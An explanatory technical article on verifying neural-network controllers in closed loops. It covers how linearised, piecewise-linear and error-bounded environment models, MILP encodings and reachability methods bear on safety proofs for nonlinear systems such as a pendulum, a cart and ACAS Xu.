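# Linearised environment models in neural network verification, and how far their conclusions hold for nonlinear systems

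## What is a linearised environment, and why do verifiers use one?

A linearised environment is a linear or piecewise-linear model that stands in for the nonlinear rule by which a neural network's surroundings change. The need for one arises when a network controls something over time, such as an aircraft or a pendulum that has to stay upright. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *OVERT* that tests can reveal failures in such a system but cannot prove that none exist. Formal verification aims to prove this for every starting point in a stated range, so it needs a mathematical description of the surroundings as well as of the network. The programs that search for such proofs work best on linear and piecewise-linear functions, but physical systems mostly follow nonlinear rules. Researchers therefore often replace those rules with a linearised model and prove properties of that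 model.

### The closed loop

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) describes the system with two functions. A transition function computes the environment's next state from its current state and the agent's action. A policy, in this field usually a trained neural network with fixed weights, computes the action from the state the agent observes. The policy and environment form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the policy computes the next action from the new state.

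Their worked example is a standard exercise from Gym, a library of simulated control tasks. A rod turns on a pivot, and the agent applies a torque to swing it up and hold it there. The state consists of the angle θ in radians, which is 0 when the rod points straight up, and the angular velocity v. The action is a torque a between −2 and 2. With gravity at 10, mass and length at 1 and a time step of 0.05 seconds, the equations reduce to

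v' = v + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15a

θ' = θ + 0.05v'

where the prime marks the value one step later. The sine term is gravity, which pushes the rod further over whichever way it leans. The torque can change the velocity by at most 0.3 per step, and gravity matches that when sin θ = 0.4, at about 0.41 radians or 24 degrees. A rod at rest just beyond that angle falls further whatever the policy does.

These equations update the angle using the new velocity v', not the old one, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce published numbers. Starting from θ = 0 and v = 0.1 with a constant torque of 0.5, they give an angle of 0.0390 and a velocity of 0.3477 after three steps. Akintunde and colleagues also state equations that use the new velocity, but they print 0.0264 and 0.3391, which are the values that result from using the old one.

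A safety property describes what must never happen in the loop. For the pendulum, it might require that from any start with θ within 0.05 radians of upright and v within 0.1 of zero, the angle stays within 0.5 radians of upright for 200 steps. (That is ten seconds, the length of an episode in the version of the task documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page.) Verifiers usually check such a property by computing reachable sets. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines these recursively, starting with the set of initial states and applying the policy and transition function to every state in each set to get the next. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the loop is safe over that horizon. Many authors also require the system to reach a goal. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls a system safe only if every trajectory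 avoids the unsafe states and also reaches a goal set at some step. A rod that stayed at 0.4 radians forever would fail this definition if the goal were a small region around upright.

In practice, the verifier often searches for a run that breaks the property. Any such run is a counterexample. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds.

### Why the network's outputs are not enough

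A network on its own is much easier to analyse than the loop it forms with its environment, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) observes that most work on network verification considers single calls of the network. Suppose a verifier proves that the network always outputs a torque to the left when the rod leans to the right. A policy that answers every rightward lean with a torque of −0.1 has this property, but the rod still falls, because at θ = 0.1 gravity adds about 0.075 to the velocity in each step and the torque removes only 0.015. Finding this failure requires knowing how the rod responds to the torque, which the network alone doesn't show.

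The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the best-known real case. Its designers compressed a very large table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks, which became a standard test for verification tools. A typical property concerns a single output, such as requiring the network to command a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the closed loop. They worked backwards from near-collisions (less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same altitude) to see whether any flight beginning outside the system's operating range could lead there. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, and still found collisions in the original system. These favourable assumptions strengthen the finding, because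 a proof of safety would have to cover at least these easy cases, but the finding concerns an early prototype.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as errors compound. Yet all but one of the formal tools in their comparison table analyse one decision at a time, largely because analysing a run of many steps is more demanding. It requires the environment's transition function at every step, whereas analysing a single decision requires no model of the environment.

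### What a solver can settle

A verifier is sound if it never declares a system safe when the model it analyses has an unsafe run, and complete if it always determines whether that model is safe. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unsure" to everything is sound. Real tools that compute rough bounds on a network's output are also sound, but they often have to answer "unsure" because the bounds are too loose. Both properties are defined relative to the model, so even if a verifier is sound and complete for a linearised pendulum, its conclusions may not hold for a real one.

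Exact answers usually come from mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which solves linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables work as switches, so the constraints can express conditions such as "if the torque exceeds 2, use 2". Akintunde and colleagues call a function linearly definable if a finite set of such constraints can express it. Piecewise-linear functions qualify, as do maximum, minimum, absolute value and if-then rules. When the policy and environment are both linearly definable and the number of steps is fixed, the verifier can chain together one copy of the constraints per step. A MILP solver can then decide exactly whether any initial state leads to an unsafe one.

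Even then, the problem is NP-complete, so every known method has a worst case in which the solving time grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Akinwande and colleagues reported in 2026 that MILP encodings still do not scale to large networks. If the number of steps is not fixed, the method of Akintunde and colleagues remains sound but is no longer complete, because it waits for the set of states reached so far to stop growing, which may never happen. They also mention that solvers round real numbers, which could in theory produce a wrong verdict, though they found no such case in their experiments.

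Most of the pendulum's loop fits this format without any approximation. The usual network consists of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any one pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network computes a single affine formula, meaning a linear one plus a constant. The formula changes with the pattern, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 units and therefore up to 2 to the power 300 conceivable patterns, so a solver has to rule out the irrelevant ones in bulk. A linear policy such as a = −10θ − 2v has one formula for every state, but it doesn't stay linear in practice either, because its output exceeds the torque limit when the rod is at rest more than 0.2 radians from upright.

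The torque limit itself is not a problem. It clips a to the range [−2, 2], and Everett notes that two additional ReLUs can express limits of this kind, for example as −2 + max(0, a + 2) − max(0, a − 2).

The remaining term, sin θ, is the only smooth nonlinearity in the two equations, and no finite set of linear constraints reproduces it over an interval of angles. The policy's inputs can also be nonlinear in θ. In the version of the task documented by the Farama Foundation, the agent receives cos θ, sin θ and the angular velocity instead of θ itself. Akintunde and colleagues let their formal agent read θ directly. Bak and Tran had the same problem with aircraft. Their flight model is linear for each turn command, but the networks take distances and angles as inputs, and computing those requires square roots and arctangents. They avoided this by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches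 the network, then running the network at each relevant grid point.

### Four models called linear

"Linear model" can mean at least four different replacements for sin θ. The choice of replacement greatly affects what we can conclude about the nonlinear system from a proof about the linear model.

The oldest is the *tangent model*. Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so one writes θ in its place:

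v' = v + 0.75θ + 0.15a

With the angle equation unchanged, the next state is now a fixed matrix times the state, plus a fixed vector times the action. At θ = 0.1 the error in the new velocity is negligible, about 0.0001. It grows to 0.015 at θ = 0.5 and to 0.43 when the rod is horizontal, which is more than full torque can change the velocity in one step.

Small errors can flip a verdict in either direction. A rod at rest at θ = 0.405, with the full torque of 2 pushing it back, falls away in the tangent model because gravity outweighs the torque. In the original equations the torque is slightly stronger and the rod returns, so the tangent model is too pessimistic. Now suppose the rod passes θ = 0.5 on its way up, with v = −1.37 and no torque, and its speed must be below 1 after the next step. The tangent model gives a speed of 0.995 and so a proof of safety, but the original equations give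 1.010, which violates the requirement.

A *time-varying linear model* takes a new tangent at each step. If an engineer expects the rod to swing up from hanging along a planned path, with angle p at step t, then at that step sin p + (θ − p) cos p replaces sin θ. With the rod hanging, gravity in this model pulls it back towards the bottom; at the horizontal gravity is a constant push; near the top it drives the rod away from upright, as in the tangent model. The matrices change with the clock, not with the state, so the model is good only while the rod keeps close to the plan. Everett writes the general form as

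next state = Aₜ × state + Bₜ × action + cₜ + noise

where the noise may take any value within known bounds. That last term deserves attention. If the bounds are wide enough to cover the error of the tangent at every state the loop can visit, the model stops being a mere approximation.

A *piecewise-linear model* divides the range of angles into regions and uses a different affine formula in each. The simplest useful version for the pendulum joins the points of the sine curve at −π, −π/2, 0, π/2 and π with straight lines. Between −π/2 and π/2, the formula is (2/π)θ. Unlike the tangent at upright, this model covers the whole circle, but its slope near upright is 0.64 where the true slope is 1. It therefore understates gravity in the region where balancing happens. In this model the full torque can hold the rod out to 0.63 radians, against 0.41 in the original. Using more pieces reduces the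 error but gives the solver more switches to handle.

Some piecewise-linear environments involve no such error. Akintunde and colleagues give the example of a cart on a frictionless track with a stop at each end, and the flight model of Bak and Tran uses an exact linear system for each of the five commands. For nonlinear environments, Akintunde and colleagues train a ReLU network, which is always piecewise linear, to imitate the transition function. For the pendulum, they trained networks on only the sine and cosine and kept the rest exact. Such a network can in principle match the original as closely as desired, but they leave the measure of closeness open and suggest average error over sample points as one option. An average does not limit the error at the worst point, and a verifier may well find that point because it searches every state. Sidrane and colleagues object to models fitted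 to data because they may lie above the original in one place and below it in another, so finding no counterexamples in the model does not establish that the original has none.

What Sidrane and colleagues use instead is a *linear model with an error band*. They replace sin θ by two piecewise-linear functions, one that is never above the sine and one that is never below it, and let the solver pick any value in between. A simple band for the pendulum, valid as long as θ stays within 0.5 of upright, is

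v + 0.75θ + 0.15a − 0.0155 ≤ v' ≤ v + 0.75θ + 0.15a + 0.0155

The model now gives a range of next states that always includes the true one. Of the four kinds of model, only this one is built to contain the true behaviour. Such a model is called an over-approximation because it allows every run of the original system and some additional ones. If every run it allows is safe, every run of the original system is safe too. In the example with the speed limit, the band reaches from 0.9795 to 1.0105, so a verifier would correctly reject the proof obtained with the tangent model.

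The inequality is guaranteed only while the angle is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the proof must also show that the angle stays in that interval, or else use a wider band. A wider band allows more runs that the original system cannot produce. For the rod at rest at 0.405 with full torque against it, the band already allows both a fall and a return, and a verifier may report the fall. Such an unsafe run, possible in the model but not in the original system, is called a spurious counterexample. A report of danger from such a model should therefore be checked, for instance by simulating the original equations from the same start. A proof of safety needs no further check of how the model treats the sine.

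Much recent work on nonlinear loops uses this approach and tries to keep the bounds tight. *OVERT* bounds functions of one variable and combines these bounds to bound larger formulas. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) bounds each component of the transition function above and below, then encodes the bounds as a MILP, as it does the network. Akinwande and colleagues relax such enclosures further, to one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound on each box of states, so that fast methods developed for networks alone can also process the environment. If the bounds are too loose, their algorithm splits the box and tries again.

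## How is a closed loop with a linear environment defined and checked?

Control theorists write the environment as a matrix equation and compute, step by step, a region guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach. This can be quick, but the region is often much larger than the set of reachable states. Researchers who study software agents translate the entire loop into constraints and use a MILP solver to check whether an unsafe state is reachable. The result is exact for the model, but solving time rises steeply with the number of steps.

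Both communities use the same small example, a cart of 1 kg on a straight track without friction. Once a second the controller picks a force a between −1 and 1 newton, which then stays constant for that second. With position p and velocity v,

p' = p + v + 0.5a

v' = v + a

These equations follow exactly from Newton's laws, so the model error is zero. Control theorists call this system the double integrator.

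### Bounding the reachable set

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) covers time-varying linear models with a ReLU network as the policy and limits on the action. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) adds bounded noise to the state and to the sensor readings. In both cases the difficulty comes from the network. A matrix turns a polygon of states into another polygon, which is easy to compute, but each ReLU can fold the set, and after a few steps the exact set may consist of an enormous number of pieces. Both methods therefore compute a simpler set that contains the exact one, and start the next step from that. This over-approximation can prove the loop safe but not unsafe. Because each step starts from a set that is already too large, the excess tends to grow with time.

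Everett and colleagues' method, *Reach-LP*, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's input x lies between −1 and 3, then max(0, x) lies between 0 and 0.75x + 0.75. An existing algorithm, CROWN, carries these bounds through all the layers and produces two affine functions of the observation, one always at or below the network's output and one always at or above it. Substituting these functions into the environment's equation gives affine bounds on the next state. Finding the largest value of an affine function over a polygon is a linear program, which solvers handle very quickly.

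Keeping the link between state and action tightens the bound. The tangent model of the pendulum is v' = v + 0.75θ + 0.15a, where a is the torque. If the rod starts at rest at an angle between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, and CROWN proves that the torque stays within 0.2 of −10θ, then v' is within 0.03 of −0.75θ, so the speed after one step is at most 0.105. A cruder method first bounds the torque alone, between −1.2 and 1.2, and then has to allow every torque in that range at every angle, including a hard push to the right when the rod already leans right, which this network never gives. It can only bound the speed by 0.255.

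*Reach-SDP* describes each ReLU with quadratic conditions instead of lines. The equation y = max(0, x) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy. Hu and colleagues add a condition for each pair of units that the difference between their outputs has the same sign as the difference between their inputs and is no larger in size. They then multiply all the conditions by adjustable weights and add them up, and a solver looks for the weights that give the smallest region. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over symmetric matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. The conditions on pairs keep information that is lost when each unit has its own separate lines. However, the matrix has a row for every unit, so large networks take a lot of computation.

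Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the cart, with a policy of two hidden layers of five units each. They measured the error as the area of the computed region divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. Since simulation can miss reachable states, this measure slightly overstates the true error. In the partitioned versions, they cut the initial set into 16 cells, analysed each cell separately and took the union of the results.

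| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, network bounded separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670.26 | 12 |

The paper's main claim, a fivefold reduction in conservatism at 150 times the speed, compares Reach-LP with 16 cells to Reach-SDP without partitioning. When both methods use 16 cells, Reach-SDP gives bounds almost three times tighter but takes about 2,500 times as long. The advantage of Reach-LP is its speed, which leaves time to cut the initial set into smaller cells. The earlier conference paper, Everett, Habibi and How (2021), *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, had claimed ten times less conservatism in half the time. Part of the later speed-up comes from a closed-form formula that replaces the linear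 program when the set of states is a box. On the cart, it gives the same bounds in 0.017 seconds instead of 0.229.

The difference in running time grows with the size of the network. For ten hidden layers of five units, Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds and Reach-LP less than 0.75. Everett and colleagues also ran Reach-LP in about 25 seconds on a linear model of a component of the International Space Station with 270 state variables. Partitioning is unlikely to help much at that size, because even halving each variable's range would produce 2^270 cells.

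### How the quadrotor became linear

Both groups also analyse a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, whose physics is nonlinear. Their model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its horizontal accelerations are gravity times the tangent of the pitch angle and minus gravity times the tangent of the roll angle, and its vertical acceleration is thrust minus gravity. As Everett and colleagues explain, the action consists of the two tangents and the thrust, so the transition function is linear in the action. It would be nonlinear if the action consisted of the angles themselves. Using the tangents loses no accuracy, because the tangent increases steadily over any sensible range of tilt and limits on the angles therefore translate directly into limits on the tangents.

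The model makes two approximations. Its state contains no tilt angles, so the modelled quadrotor reaches any commanded tilt instantly, while a real one has to rotate first. It also computes sideways acceleration using gravity as a fixed factor, which is correct only while lift equals weight. A real quadrotor that tilts and raises its thrust at the same time accelerates sideways faster than the model predicts.

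Everett and colleagues then convert the continuous equations into 0.1-second steps using Euler integration, which updates the position with the old velocity and omits the half-acceleration term in the cart's equations. At a constant 1 m/s², this misplaces the vehicle by 5 millimetres per step, or 6 centimetres after the 12 steps they show. The exact step for a constant action is also linear, so they could have avoided this error. None of this matters much for comparing algorithms, but the computed boxes enclose the reachable states of the Euler model, and the paper gives no bound on how far a flying quadrotor can deviate from that model.

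### The neural agent-environment system

Akintunde and colleagues define an *environment* as a set of states with a transition function. Their *neural agent* is a feed-forward ReLU network that observes the whole state and has no memory, so it always acts the same way in the same state. An environment, an agent and a set of initial states make up a *neural agent-environment system*. The system is linearly definable if its transition function and set of initial states are. This definition places no condition on the agent because every ReLU network is linearly definable.

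The definition doesn't require a single matrix equation, so the environment may switch between rules. In their version of the cart, the track is 10 metres long and has a stop at each end. Let p* = p + v + 0.5a be the position the cart would reach on an endless track. The next state is then

(p*, v + a) if p* is between 0 and 10

(10, 0) if p* is above 10

(0, 0) if p* is below 0

This environment is linearly definable without approximation, but it is still an idealisation. Under the rule, a cart at 9.9 metres with a velocity of 0.5 m/s and a force of −1 moves freely and is back at 9.9 metres after one second. That path reaches 10.025 metres in between, so the cart would have hit the stop. A verifier that uses this transition function cannot find that collision, however exact its answers are.

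### From one ReLU to n steps

To pass the loop to a MILP solver, Akintunde and colleagues give every ReLU unit a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. If x is the unit's input and y its output, the constraints are

y ≥ x

y ≤ x + Mδ

y ≥ 0

y ≤ M(1 − δ)

where M is a constant larger than any magnitude x can have. With δ = 0, the first two lines force y = x, and the third then allows this only if x is not negative. With δ = 1, the last two lines force y = 0, and the first allows this only if x is not positive. So for every x, the only y that satisfies the constraints is max(0, x). This is known as the big-M encoding.

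M must be large enough for the range of values x can take. Suppose x can be −3 but M is only 2. When x is −3, δ = 0 requires y to be both −3 and at least 0, and δ = 1 requires y to be both at most −1 and at least 0. Neither is possible, so the encoding silently removes every run in which x is −3. If one of those runs was unsafe, the verifier may declare the system safe when it isn't.

An M that is far too large keeps the encoding sound but slows the solver. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take fractional values, which gives a quick bound on the answer. For x = −3 the true output is 0, but the fractional version allows outputs up to 3.5 with M = 10 and up to 48.5 with M = 100. With the larger M, the solver therefore has to try many more switch settings before it can exclude anything.

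For a run of n steps, the encoding contains n copies of the network's constraints and n copies of the environment's, each with its own variables. Equations set the action in each copy of the environment equal to the network's output, and the next state equal to the network's input one step later. Further constraints require the first state to be an initial state and the last to be a target state, usually an unsafe one. The program grows in proportion to n. In the pendulum experiments of Akintunde and colleagues, each step added about 1,214 constraints and 246 switches.

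For example, a policy with a single ReLU could set the force to a = 1 − max(0, v). A cart that starts at rest at position 0 then accelerates to 1 m/s in the first second and coasts, so after n seconds it is at n − 0.5 metres until it meets the stop. If the target is "position at least 10", the program for 10 steps has no solution, because the cart has only reached 9.5. The program for 11 steps has a solution, and the values of its variables give the cart's position at every step.

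Akintunde and colleagues prove that this correspondence always holds: the program has a solution exactly when some initial state leads to a target state after n steps. In one direction, any such run supplies a solution, since one can simply fill in the values that occur along it. In the other direction, suppose the solver has found a solution. Its first state is an allowed initial state. The network's constraints permit only one action for that state, and the environment's constraints permit only one next state for that action. The second state is therefore the one the model really produces, and the same argument applies at every later step. (The theorem concerns step n alone. To cover all steps up to n, one can solve a program for each.)

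The proof uses the environment only through its constraints. If these come from a ReLU network that approximates a pendulum, the theorem holds exactly for that network and does not involve the pendulum's original equations. Akintunde and colleagues observe that the effect of the approximation increases with the number of steps, so longer runs need finer approximations.

### How hard the problem is

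Akintunde and colleagues prove that reachability in a given number of steps is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a claimed unsafe start is easy to check by running the loop from it. To show that it is also NP-hard, they use a known encoding of the logic problem 3-SAT in a ReLU network, which can produce a certain output exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. They pair this network with an environment that only copies the action into the state, which makes reachability NP-hard even for a single step. Restricting the environment to be linear does not remove this hardness, because copying is already linear.

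Without a limit on the number of steps, their procedure finishes only if the set of reached states stops growing. This happens for the cart with the single-ReLU policy, because the cart reaches the stop at step 11 and stays there. Checking 12 steps therefore covers all of its future behaviour. On an endless track, the cart would occupy a new position every second, and the procedure would never finish.

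No program can close this gap in general, because reachability over unlimited time is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, ISoLA 2024) proves this even for a trivial environment and a network with a fixed depth and only three inputs and outputs.

A counter machine shows why. It is a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether a counter is zero and jump to another line. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, and no algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary counter machine will halt. The machine's state consists of the current line number and the values of the two counters. A ReLU network can compute the next value of all three. For example, it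 can test for zero with max(0, 1 − c), which is 1 if the counter c is 0 and 0 if c is any larger whole number. If the environment copies the network's output into the state, the closed loop runs the machine. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches the halting line would therefore require solving the halting problem.

The problem remains undecidable even if the states are restricted to a bounded region. Instead of c, one can store 1 divided by 2 to the power c, which always lies between 0 and 1, and halve or double it where the machine would add or subtract 1. However, the construction relies on unlimited precision, which no physical cart or pendulum has. Undecidability also doesn't rule out methods that settle many individual systems, and later work has looked for them.

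### Memory, chance and time

Researchers have extended the 2018 formalism in several directions, always requiring that the system be linearly definable. Akintunde, Kevorchian, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, gave the agent a memory by making its policy a recurrent network, which passes some of its internal values on to the next step. They unrolled this network into a feed-forward one, with a copy for each step. The unrolled network becomes very large as the number of steps grows, as Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) point out in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) avoided this by encoding the recurrent network directly as a MILP.

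In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020, with a longer journal version later), Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio allowed the same state and action to lead to several possible next states, as when a gust of wind may or may not blow. The possible futures then form a tree. They used a branching-time logic, which can express that something holds on every branch or on at least one. For example, a property can state that the aircraft stays level whatever the wind does, or that some pattern of wind brings it down. For unlimited time this problem is undecidable too, so they worked with properties that look a fixed number of steps ahead. The tree can still grow fast, since two possible outcomes per step give 1,024 branches after ten steps.

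Hosseini and colleagues combine these features. Their systems contain several agents, each with its own memory and its own partial view of the state, in an environment that may have more than one possible next state. They express properties in linear temporal logic, which describes single runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". These operators can be nested, for example to require that an agent eventually reaches a landmark and then always stays near it. Verification is decidable if the property covers only a fixed number of steps, again using a MILP with one copy of the constraints per step. They prove that it is undecidable for the full logic.

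To save time, their program first computes a lower and an upper bound for every variable at each step, and calls the MILP solver only if these bounds don't settle the question. A small recurrent network from their paper shows what such bounds miss. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and updates its output z by

z' = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + z)

starting from z = 0. The first inner term can be as large as 1 and the second as small as 0, so the bounds let z grow by 1 per step, up to 3 after three steps. In fact the two extremes never coincide. Whenever the first term is positive, the second is at least as large, so z stays at 0 for ever. The MILP keeps the connection between the terms and proves that z never exceeds 2 in three steps, which the bounds could not.

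The bounds are useful even when they don't settle the question. Here they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) is always active and needs no switch. Hosseini and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated moon lander by checking whether its tilt is below π/30 after a given number of steps. At five steps, the 2019 method took 8,649 seconds, the direct encoding of 2023 took 78, and the new program took 50. At six steps, the 2019 method exceeded the 10,000-second limit. At ten steps, the direct encoding took 1,392 seconds and the new program took 396, but ten steps are a very short part of a landing. In a task with two or four agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

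To check properties over unlimited time, they use three partial methods, each of which may end without an answer. The simplest is to examine a finite number of steps. This can refute an "always" property by finding a violation, and confirm an "eventually" property if every run reaches the goal within those steps.

The second method searches for a lasso, a run that returns to exactly the same state and memory without having reached its goal. Since the system can repeat that cycle indefinitely, it is not guaranteed to reach the goal. An "always" property can be confirmed by finding an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the initial states and that the system never leaves. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever.

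An invariant can succeed where collecting states fails, as with the cart on the endless track. Suppose the claim is that the cart's velocity always stays between 0 and 1 under the policy a = 1 − max(0, v). Collecting the reachable states never finishes, because the set of positions keeps growing. The alternative is to start from every state, say all velocities between −2 and 2, and follow them forward. The velocities all lie between −1 and 1 after one step, and between 0 and 1 after two. The first steps from the real initial state also satisfy the claim, since the velocity is 0 and then 1, so the claim always holds. Hosseini and colleagues include both searches in their algorithm.

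The environments in their single-agent experiments, which include a cart-pole and a pendulum, have nonlinear transition functions, which they replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. They call the assumption of linear definability "insignificant", partly because nonlinear systems can be approximated to any precision. For a fixed number of steps, it is reasonable to expect the model's results to hold for the true system, provided someone bounds the accumulated error. Over unlimited time, they can fail to hold however good the approximation is. Suppose the true rule is x' = 1.001x, the model is x' = x, both start at 1, and the question is whether x eventually exceeds 2. The model stays at 1, which is a lasso, so the exact answer for the model is no, but the true system passes 2 at step 694. If the true factor were 1.000001, the model's error on the first step would be a thousand times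 smaller, but its answer would still be wrong, because the true system would pass 2 at step 693,148.

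## What did studies find when they replaced nonlinear dynamics with a linear model?

Researchers at Imperial College London and King's College London have verified neural policies for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a simulated moon lander, each time replacing the nonlinear equations with a piecewise-linear model. They found faults in some policies and declared others safe, in one case for unlimited time, but they did not bound the model error in any of their papers. Two of the pendulum papers include enough numbers to measure the error at a few points, and the faults reported in them also occur in the nonlinear equations. The safety proofs are harder to judge because a proof contains no single run that someone could repeat in the original equations.

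### A network that imitates the environment

In their 2018 paper, Akintunde and colleagues call a ReLU network that imitates a nonlinear environment an *environment approximator*. If f is the function that the network computes, it has error ε if

m(f, e) ≤ ε

where e is the true transition function and m is an error metric, a rule that condenses all the differences between f and e into one number. The definition accepts any metric, including an average over sample points.

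A network that approximates the sine around the whole circle with an average error of 0.001 could still be wrong by 0.3 at the upright position, if the error formed a spike about 0.04 radians wide and were zero everywhere else. In the pendulum's equations, an error of 0.3 in the sine changes the velocity by 0.225 in one step, three quarters of the change that full torque can produce. If the spike pushed the rod towards failure, the solver would probably find it and report a fault that the pendulum doesn't have. A spike that pushed the other way could hide a real fault.

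Akintunde and colleagues justify the approach with the universal approximation theorem, which Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989. It implies that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error above zero, some neural network stays within that error everywhere in the region. This covers the worst case, but the theorem only establishes that such a network exists. Training produces one particular network by reducing the error on sample points. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this network will be accurate across the region, and it provides no way to measure the network's error.

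For the sine alone, straight lines joining points on the curve spaced h radians apart have a worst-case error of at most h²/8, so 29 equal pieces around the circle keep the error below 0.006. One can write down the weights of a ReLU network that computes these lines, without any training.

Akintunde and colleagues instead trained their networks for the sine and cosine, and the paper doesn't state the error of either one.

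### One step of the pendulum

The paper's first test of its program, NSVerify, used a rod that leans left and is already moving left (negative angle and velocity). The starting angles ranged from −π/8 to −π/16 and the velocities from −0.18 to −0.10. The test checked whether the velocity could reach −0.20 or beyond in the next step. The resulting problem had 1,214 constraints and 975 variables, and the solver needed about 50 milliseconds.

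The solver found a run that starts from θ = −0.049 and v = −0.165, where the policy applies a torque of −0.018, slightly in the direction of the fall, and the velocity becomes −0.200. Akintunde and colleagues call this a possible bug, since the policy should push to the right, and suggest using the result to generate more training examples. For the mirror-image case on the right-hand side, the solver proved that the velocity never reaches 0.20. They conclude that the policy does not behave symmetrically and suspect that the cause is a bias in the training data or a side effect of the training algorithm.

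The failing run's starting angle is outside the printed range, which ends at −0.196. The angle equals −π/64 to three decimals, and the paper's later experiments limit the starting angle to π/64, so the printed range may be a misprint. The correct range affects how strong a result the proof on the right-hand side is. If the angles go up to π/8, the policy can keep v below 0.20 at the far corner of the range (θ = π/8, v = 0.18) only by pushing left with a torque of more than 1.78, close to the maximum of 2. A torque of just over 0.11 is enough if the angles only go up to π/64.

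### Replaying the printed runs

NSVerify prints the torque along with the states, so anyone can put the same numbers into the original equations. The paper does not report this comparison. The exact velocities below were recalculated from its three printed steps.

| Angle and velocity before | Torque | Velocity after, as printed | Velocity after, exact equations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.049, −0.165 | −0.018 | −0.200 | −0.2044 | 0.0044 |
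| 0.049, 0.115 | −1.54 | −0.075 | −0.0793 | 0.0043 |
| 0.045, −0.075 | −0.93 | −0.176 | −0.1808 | 0.0048 |

Rounding in the printed numbers can explain a gap of at most about 0.002. The printed angles agree with the equations, which use the new velocity to update the angle. The error therefore comes from the velocity equation, where the model approximates only the sine term. Dividing the gaps by 0.75 shows that the network's value for sin θ was about 0.006 too high at all three angles.

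In each step, the model's velocity is too far to the right, as if a constant extra torque of 0.03 were acting on the rod. The fault on the left is therefore real, and the true velocity of −0.204 misses the limit by more than the velocity in the model. The asymmetry is probably real too. If the error has the same sign across both ranges, it made faults harder to find on the left and easier to find on the right, yet the solver found one only on the left.

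A proof of safety for the left-hand side would have been less trustworthy. If the fastest leftward velocity in the model had been −0.198, the solver would have declared the policy safe, but with the same error the true velocity would have been about −0.202, outside the safe range.

### Up to eight steps

The next experiment started the rod anywhere between upright and π/64 to the right, with a velocity between 0 and 0.3. It tested whether the rod's angle could still be at or above a threshold after n steps. If so, the policy had failed to bring the rod close enough to vertical from at least one start. Akintunde and colleagues report failures for small n and none once n is large enough, with smaller thresholds needing more steps. The solver took the following times in seconds.

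| Steps | π/70 | π/100 | π/200 | π/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 8.19 | 8.26 | 7.42 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 20.29 | 16.91 | 17.06 | 18.44 |
| 7 | 38.49 | 32.51 | 69.95 | 29.11 |
| 8 | 77.42 | 83.29 | 149.81 | 99.77 |

Eight steps cover 0.4 seconds of a ten-second episode. Verification times grew by factors of 9 to 33 between five and eight steps, although the number of constraints grew only in proportion to the number of steps.

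Some of the failures would occur under any policy. If the rod starts at π/64 with a velocity of 0.3, even full torque to the left leaves it at 0.051 after one step, 0.040 after two and 0.015 after three. The four thresholds are 0.045, 0.031, 0.016 and 0.006, so no policy can meet any of them after one step, any but the loosest after two, or the tightest (π/500) after three.

The paper prints one failing run from this experiment, for two steps and a threshold of π/100. The run, shown in the last two rows of the replay table, ends at an angle of 0.037 and a velocity of −0.176. Running both steps in the original equations with the same torques gives 0.036 and −0.185. The angle is still above the threshold of 0.031, so this failure is real too. In the exact run, the policy would receive a slightly different state before the second step and might output a slightly different torque, but it would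 need to push left by about 0.6 more to meet the threshold. After two steps, the velocity error has doubled to 0.009.

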